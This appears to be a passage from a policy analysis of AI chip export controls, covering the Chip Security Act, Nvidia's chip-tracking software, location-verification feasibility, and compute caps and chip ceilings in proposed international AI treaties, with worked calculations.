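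But an odometer doesn't stop the car, so the comparison supports verification better than disablement. IFP's design, a flexHEG, goes further because it could refuse unlicensed training runs or disable a chip after tampering. Nvidia would presumably call both features kill switches, although the chip would respond to tampering without an outside command.

### China's complaint about the H20

In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The Trump administration had reversed a restriction on H20 sales weeks earlier. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the regulators cited claims by US experts that the chips could track users or be disabled remotely. Nvidia strongly denied this, and nobody has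 published evidence of a backdoor in the H20.

The regulators seem to have been responding more to American discussion of such features than to anything they had found in the chip. The episode is therefore poor evidence about the H20 itself, but it does show a commercial risk, since talk of a shut-off was enough to cause trouble for a product that, according to Nvidia, didn't have one. Chinese regulators would have a much stronger case against an Nvidia chip that actually needed a foreign license.

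China might also have had other motives for objecting. It wants its companies to buy domestic chips. CSIS notes that Beijing used earlier US export controls to justify large investments in the Chinese chip designers Biren and Moore Threads, and expects it to use even limited tracking requirements the same way. When US lawmakers moved to add three chip measures to the annual defense bill in July 2026, Beijing condemned the move (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

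It's hard to say how much a chip-level control would add to a push already under way. It may add very little for the most advanced chips, because one of those three measures, the planned ban on Blackwell sales, would leave no legal sales to lose. It could add more for less advanced chips, since Nvidia still made $2.4 billion selling them in China in its latest reported quarter, according to Faisal.

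### What would a foreign buyer pay for a chip that someone else can stop?

The larger commercial risk may be lost sales in other countries. CSIS warns that buyers in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe could turn to suppliers that seem more neutral, and suggests that companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit. It compares this to the F-35, an American fighter jet that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying or decided against. Their reasons included US control through the jet's software, but also rising costs and a wish for strategic autonomy, so it is unclear how much the software mattered. AI chip buyers also have fewer alternatives than fighter jet buyers, since no French, German, Dutch or Israeli company rivals Nvidia in chips for large training runs.

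A simple calculation gives a sense of what distrust could cost. Suppose a buyer expects to use a $30,000 chip for three years but thinks there is a 5% chance, at the start of each year, that a political dispute will stop it for good. The expected use is:

0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ ≈ 2.71 years

That is about 10% less than three years, so the buyer might pay about $2,900 less per chip, or $2.9 billion less for a million chips. The 5% is invented. A close ally might put the risk near zero, while a government on poor terms with Washington might refuse to buy the chips at any price. The calculation applies to licensing, because a chip that only reports its location would still give the full three years of use.

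Supporters reply that many of these buyers would otherwise get fewer chips or none. IFP argues that built-in safeguards would make it feasible to export AI chips broadly, and Burga's plan, described earlier, would have let some companies import more than eight times as many chips if the chips had certified security features. A licensed chip is an improvement for a buyer who cannot get an unrestricted one, but a buyer who can already get as many unrestricted chips as it wants would only lose. The strength of the sales objection therefore depends on whether the government would relax its export rules in exchange, and the Chip Security Act's main requirements include no commitment to do so.

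### What the Chip Security Act requires

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025. It covers advanced data center chips already subject to export controls, and CSIS reports that the draft excluded consumer hardware. Companies would have to equip each chip with a "chip security mechanism" before exporting it, and to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares its wording with the original. Rehman has no legal training but quotes the main clauses in full.

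| Provision | May 2025 version | Committee version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First mechanism in place | 180 days after the bill becomes law | One year after |
| What counts | Location verification | A method the Commerce Department chooses, such as location signals or periodic inspections |
| Rules for reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days after the bill becomes law | One year after |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Due after one year | Due after two years |
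| If the study finds them appropriate | The department "shall" require them | The department "may" require them, up to two years after the study |

Both versions of the bill mainly aim to detect whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Neither would by itself make a chip stop, limit the size of a cluster or cap a training run. The committee version doesn't require anything inside the chip, because a program of inspections or inventories would be enough. It also limits the first phase to techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law. That condition would be hard for on-chip licensing to meet, because no chipmaker has announced a working license for AI chips.

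Both versions allow for further requirements in the second phase. According to CSIS, the May 2025 draft would have the government study features such as tamper protection and "functionality throttling" (slowing a chip down), which it could then make mandatory. CSIS also reports that the draft prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. That rule would seem to forbid a secret kill switch, but it might permit a license if the owner could challenge a refusal before the chip stopped. The committee version keeps the study of "enhanced" mechanisms and leaves the final decision to the commerce secretary. If the bill became law this month and the department used all the time allowed, those mechanisms would not become mandatory until December 2030.

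Rehman wants the department to act much sooner and points out that owners could prepare for the bill's "periodic" inspections. Random inspections would be harder to fool, which matters because a smuggler fooled inspectors in Malaysia.

The bill is now close to passing. On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to add it and two other chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that this was the first time he had signaled support for the measures. Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that congressional leaders could release the full package within days. The wording could still change before Congress votes.

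### Is tracking feasible?

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a physicist by training and a cosponsor of the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives "never put anything in writing", but that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". The magazine published the interview on 12 November, and Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarizes it.

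This account is one side's memory of private conversations, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions about it. But Nvidia's next steps make it more believable. On 30 November, the company made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some foreign cloud companies and described the software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. The industry association also represents chipmakers that may not have similar software ready, so its doubts and Nvidia's private confidence could both have been sincere.

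One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies to a server whose position is known. The server sends a nonce, and the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back. Since no signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, the delay sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = 300 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip replied to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it would have to be within 1,500 kilometers of the server, and so outside mainland China. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply.

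Critics cited by CSIS argue that smugglers could defeat location checks based on response time by adding artificial delays or routing traffic through other countries. Either method would slow the chip's reply, making the chip seem farther from the server, never closer. Smugglers could use delays to keep a chip's location uncertain, but to fake a permitted location they would need to extract the chip's key and answer from near the server. Extracting the key would take the kind of physical attack that a license also has to resist.

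Reliability is a better objection. Some data centers have no outside connection, and CSIS notes that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a missing reply doesn't prove the chip was stolen. The committee version of the bill partly addresses this. It would require the department to allow reasonable time to check or repair a mechanism before an owner must report a failure. If 1% of a cluster's 100,000 chips failed to reply one month, the operator would have to account for 1,000 chips. If a license required the same reply, those 1,000 chips would stop, along with any training job that included them.

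Tracking also looks affordable. CSIS estimates that a firmware update would cost less than $1 million and that a worldwide network of 100 to 500 servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The highest first-year total from these estimates, $13.5 million, is the price of about 450 chips at $30,000 each. Companies would also have to pay for audits, legal work and staff. CSIS warns that major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years, and that designing a leading chip costs over $500 million. Such a redesign would be a serious problem if the law required new hardware within six months, but the committee version allows a year and accepts inspections.

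The more basic limitation is that knowing a chip's location reveals little about its use. CSIS notes that a chip in Singapore could be used by an American university or a Chinese military contractor. A chip license has the same limitation. CSIS would put more effort into investigators, customer checks by cloud companies and voluntary verification.

### How far Nvidia has moved

Nvidia was under heavy pressure over smuggling by the time of the announcement on 30 November. Three days later, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). His position was that the company had not knowingly sold advanced chips to anyone who diverted them to China (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*).

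Besides requiring Fleet Intelligence for some customers, NVIDIA promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery and to apply the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access to chips worldwide. It is also hiring a chief compliance officer, and its board has a new committee to oversee export controls.

These steps are a real change in policy, but their reach is limited. Analysts cited by CSIS in 2025 estimated that more than a million of Nvidia's downgraded chips had reached China through gray markets, roughly ten times the number of GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers. A smuggler would not install the software, so Nvidia presumably enforces the requirement mainly by refusing further sales and support. The new requirement also weakens Nvidia's earlier distinction between user-controlled software and imposed controls, because the foreign cloud companies it covers can no longer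 decline the software. Nvidia has not changed its position on kill switches.

### Which objections apply to tracking, and which to licensing?

| Objection | Main source | Against tracking | Against licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new weakness for attackers | Nvidia | Moderate, since a connection to an outside server could expose the system | Strong, since an attack on the authority could stop chips |
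| Loss of owner control | Nvidia | Weak, if the data stays limited to location | Strong, and built into the purpose |
| Lost foreign sales | CSIS | Moderate, mainly where buyers distrust US monitoring | Strong, unless buyers gain access to more chips |
| A push toward Chinese chips | CSIS | Weak, since export controls already provide most of it | Moderate, mainly in countries that can still choose |
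| Unreliable equipment | CSIS | Moderate, since failures create work for the owner | Strong, since failures interrupt computing |
| Cost and immaturity | Semiconductor Industry Association, CSIS | Weak for inspections and simple location checks | Strong today, though it may weaken with development |

The ratings against licensing assume that a refusal stops the chip completely. Long licenses and guaranteed uses would soften several objections but also make the limit less effective. Supporters largely accept that the technology is immature. IFP proposes a three-year public program, costing about $30 million, to produce a mature prototype because it doubts that companies would develop the technology soon enough on their own.

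Opponents of tracking also have reason to worry that it could lead to licensing. A chip that signs replies to a location server already has much of what a license needs, including a protected key and firmware that handles regular requests. A later update could make the chip stop working when a check failed. It would still be difficult to keep a determined owner from bypassing this restriction, but honest customers would be subject to it immediately.

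Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster plans to propose something close to this in the new year, a bill that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. Nvidia's private assurances, as he described them, concerned the tracking measures in the Chip Security Act, so they are not evidence that the company considers his next bill feasible.

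## What would per-run limits add under a ceiling on the number of chips?

A ceiling on the number of chips limits how much computing the world can do in a year. A per-run cap limits how much of that computing can go into one model. To see how they interact, take the chip from the earlier examples, which has a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and runs at 40% utilization. In a year it performs:

10^15 × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP

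A training run of 10^24 FLOP therefore takes about 80 chip-years, equivalent to 80 chips running for a year or 960 for a month. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 7,900 chip-years.

### Each limit alone

| Rule | Total computing in a year | Largest run in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of one million chips | 1.26 × 10^28 FLOP | 1.26 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Cap of 10^26 FLOP per run | Grows with the number of chips | 10^26 FLOP |
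| Both | 1.26 × 10^28 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP, up to 126 times |

With only the ceiling, someone who controlled all million chips could finish a 10^26 run in less than three days. A ceiling could prevent such runs by itself only if it were extremely low. To make a 10^26 run take a full year, it would have to limit the whole world to about 7,900 chips, fewer than a tenth of the number in one leading developer's training cluster. Almost every present use of AI would have to stop under that limit.

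In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) considered having governments destroy existing chips and close the factories. A country that later broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They preferred to let people keep the chips and to monitor their use, so that existing AI services could continue.

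A per-run cap without a ceiling on the number of chips would not limit total computing power. If the world's stock doubled to two million chips, developers could complete 252 capped runs a year instead of 126, and they could also run twice as many copies of the finished models. Aarne and Petrie (2025) explain why this could worry rival states in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, the flexHEG report on international security. A state with more chips could run more AI research assistants. These might find better algorithms, which would improve the assistants. Suppose one state has 600,000 chips and another has 400,000, under a cap of 10^25 FLOP. Their largest models would use the same training computation, but the first state would have 50% more computing power for everything else.

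A ceiling on total computing would weaken that feedback loop. Aarne and Petrie think governments could enforce the ceiling without flexHEGs, by tracking the chip supply chain. A chip that can refuse work is therefore most useful for enforcing the per-run cap, though it could also make the ceiling easier to enforce.

### Licenses as an inventory

To enforce a ceiling, an authority has to know how many chips exist and who has them. Under the draft treaty, each country would have 120 days to list its chip clusters, including the type, number and location of the chips and their serial numbers where available. It would update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

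Licensing would produce much of this list automatically. Each license names one chip, so the authority's records would show the largest number of licensed chips that could be running. The authority could then enforce the ceiling by limiting licenses. If it never had more than a million licenses in force, the number of chips in warehouses would matter much less. To lower the ceiling by a tenth, it could let 100,000 licenses lapse, which would be much quicker than collecting and destroying 100,000 chips.

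Because newer chips are faster, the authority would have to limit total capacity instead of the number of licenses. The draft treaty allows for this by measuring capacity in H100-equivalents.

Licenses would be especially useful when chips disappear. Aarne and Petrie warn that a government could report chips as lost while secretly moving them to a hidden data center. Suppose 1% of a million chips go missing. With only a register, those 10,000 chips could perform 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP over the next year. With 30-day licenses, the chips would have an average of 15 days left on their licenses and could perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a 24-fold reduction, but still five times the draft treaty's limit on a single run.

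However, license records show only which chips have requested licenses. A chip that stops requesting them may have broken down, been put in storage, or been unlocked. The records would look the same in all three cases, so the authority would still need inspections and certificates of destruction. The records would also omit chips that never had a license check.

### Where uncontrolled chips could come from

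At first, the largest source would be chips that already exist. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chipmakers' sales records and government registries, followed by a recall to add controls to some of the older chips. They expect the census to find most of the chips, because a fairly small number of multinational companies own the great majority. But they concede that proving no government had a secret data center would be hard.

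Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents, using clues such as satellite images and power lines. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They also estimate, very roughly, that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is a large number of chips to track down under a treaty.

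New chips could come from countries outside the agreement. This is difficult because only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and two or three companies dominate production of the fast memory that AI chips use. But China has a growing supply chain of its own. If a country outside the agreement made 10,000 chips a month and used each one immediately, it could perform about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP in the first six months. Aarne and Petrie point out that a country leaving an agreement this way would do so gradually, giving the others time to react.

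A factory inside the agreement could also secretly make chips with faulty controls. Aarne and Petrie suggest thorough tests on a random sample of perhaps one chip in 1,000. If a factory slipped in 1,000 compromised chips, and the tests always recognized one, the chance of catching at least one would be:

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

The chance would be over 99.99% for 10,000 compromised chips but only about 15% for 160. Chips would also be assigned to customers at random, so that a conspirator could not simply buy the compromised batch.

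Finally, an owner could declare chips for inference and use them for training. Suppose owners declare 900,000 of a million chips for inference but secretly train on 5% of those. These 45,000 chips could perform 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP in six months. They would be within the ceiling and have valid licenses, so neither control would reveal the violation. A per-run cap that the chips enforced would add the most in this case, because the shared log described earlier, if it worked, would track data moving between chips whatever the owner had declared.

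### Six months with a tenth of the stock

Suppose the ceiling is one million chips and every chip with controls obeys the cap, but 10% of the stock has no controls. If one organization secretly held all 100,000 of those chips, in six months it could perform:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 1.58 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP

That is six times a cap of 10^26 and 630 times a cap of 10^24. The next table shows how far the uncontrolled share would have to fall.

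| Uncontrolled share | Chips | Largest run in six months | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 7 hours |
| 1% | 10,000 | 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 days |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 29 days |
| 0.01% | 100 | 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 289 days |

These are worst cases, because in practice the uncontrolled chips would have many different owners. Most of the chips would also be in known data centers, where inspectors could watch them, making them less dangerous than uncontrolled chips that inspectors can't locate.

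An organization could make its chips harder to find by spreading them out. The draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside declared sites, so 100,000 chips could form 6,250 groups of that size. Connecting the groups to run one job would break the rules, but slow internet links between them would be hard to notice. If the efficiency losses estimated earlier for low-communication training continued at this scale, the training run would achieve about as much as a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in a single cluster.

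Memory would be a tighter constraint. The draft treaty also limits each unmonitored group to the memory of 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes, partly to prevent this kind of training. At 20 bytes per parameter, that is enough for a model of 64 billion parameters, or a larger one if the developer moves some of the data to ordinary memory. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, using 10^26 FLOP on a 64-billion-parameter model would take about 260 trillion tokens, roughly 17 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The organization could still exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP, but it would struggle to make good use of all its chips.

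Researchers disagree about how much a small stock of uncontrolled chips matters. Aarne and Petrie expect developers with the most computing power to stay ahead and use their better models for defense, so governing the most advanced models would be enough. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the world's stock. Their view is more convincing under a tight cap, because the cap prevents law-abiding developers from staying ahead. If everyone else had to stop at 10^24 FLOP, an organization with a few thousand hidden chips could train the largest new model in the world.

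### Four proposals

The draft treaty sets the strictest limits. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Any run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the code used only permitted methods. The limit of 16 chips outside declared sites supports these thresholds. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization. At the slower rate used in this section's examples, the chips would need about five years.

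Inspectors would do most of the enforcement. The draft lists remote disabling as one option for later because, by its estimate, chip controls that could resist a state cheating in secret will take another two to five years. Until then, if inspectors could not verify what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off. If owners used just 1% of a million chips for runs averaging 10^23 FLOP, inspectors would have about 1,260 runs to approve each year, or more than three a day.

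The draft has no fixed ceiling on the world's chips, but it would allow the treaty's governing council to limit annual production. Such a limit works slowly:

eventual stock = chips made per year × years each chip stays in use

If chips last three years, a limit of 333,000 new chips a year would eventually hold the total at about a million. The council would have to lower the limit as chips became faster, although the draft would also restrict research into better AI chips and training methods.

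*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, the "pause button" proposal, relies more on the chips. It would combine FLOP caps, licenses and fixed sets with production quotas, a registry of chip factories and records of each chip's owners. It compares the quotas to the annual limits the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled drugs. This is the fullest combination of a ceiling with limits inside the chip, but the proposal gives no number for either, so it is hard to say how many uncontrolled chips it could tolerate.

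Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes much higher limits in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. His training cap starts at 10^27 FLOP, and developers would have to report totals above 10^25. He would also limit a running AI system to 10^20 FLOP per second, the output of 250,000 of the example chips. Connected models would count as one system, so a developer could not avoid this limit by dividing the work among them. The speed limit would restrict some computing that a training cap does not.

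In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre relies on national laws, with controls on chips as a backup. The chips would connect only to others on an approved list and would stop when a metered license ran out. Later, they would also report their use directly to an international agency that could raise or lower the cap. The United States would act first, but Aguirre suggests that it warn other countries it might lift its pause if they did not follow. He believes existing chips have the features needed for a first version, though nobody has shown that the H100 can enforce a license.

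The flexHEG report compares possible agreements without recommending particular limits. The chips would block forbidden runs under a ruleset-based agreement but would not refuse anything under a verification-based one. Aarne and Petrie also describe a simpler arrangement in which each bloc could refuse licenses for much of the other blocs' computing.

| Proposal | Limit on one run | Limit on the number of chips | What the chip would refuse | What inspectors or officials would check |
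|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Optional limit on annual production | Nothing at first | Sites, chips, code and training data |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | A FLOP cap, with no number chosen | Production quotas | Work beyond its cap or license, and fast links outside its group | Factories, owners and cloud customers |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP | None | Unapproved connections and unlicensed work | Companies' reports of the computing they used |
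| Aarne and Petrie | Open to negotiation | Optional | Forbidden runs, but only in a ruleset-based agreement | Factories, chip registers and signs of tampering |

How complete the controls must be depends heavily on the choice of cap. An organization would need about 160 uncontrolled chips to break the draft treaty's limit within six months, and about 160,000 to break Aguirre's. His cap could therefore hold for at least the first nine months in the example where 10% of a million chips are uncontrolled. But it would permit training runs 1,000 times larger than the draft treaty allows, which Scher and colleagues consider far too dangerous.

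### If a state breaks the agreement

Chips that enforce a cap could put law-abiding states at a disadvantage. Suppose one state secretly learns to unlock 100,000 chips, and the others need 90 days to remove the cap from their own. By then, the first state could have trained a model with 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Under a verification-based agreement, the others could respond as soon as they detected the violation, because nothing in their chips would stop them. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable, if it addressed the original risks.

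But a state could also leave such an agreement at any moment. If it had all one million chips and could use them efficiently together, it could pass 10^24 FLOP in about 42 minutes and 10^26 in three days. With 100,000 chips, reaching 10^26 would take 29 days. A lower ceiling would therefore give other governments more time to respond, even if the chips could not block the run.
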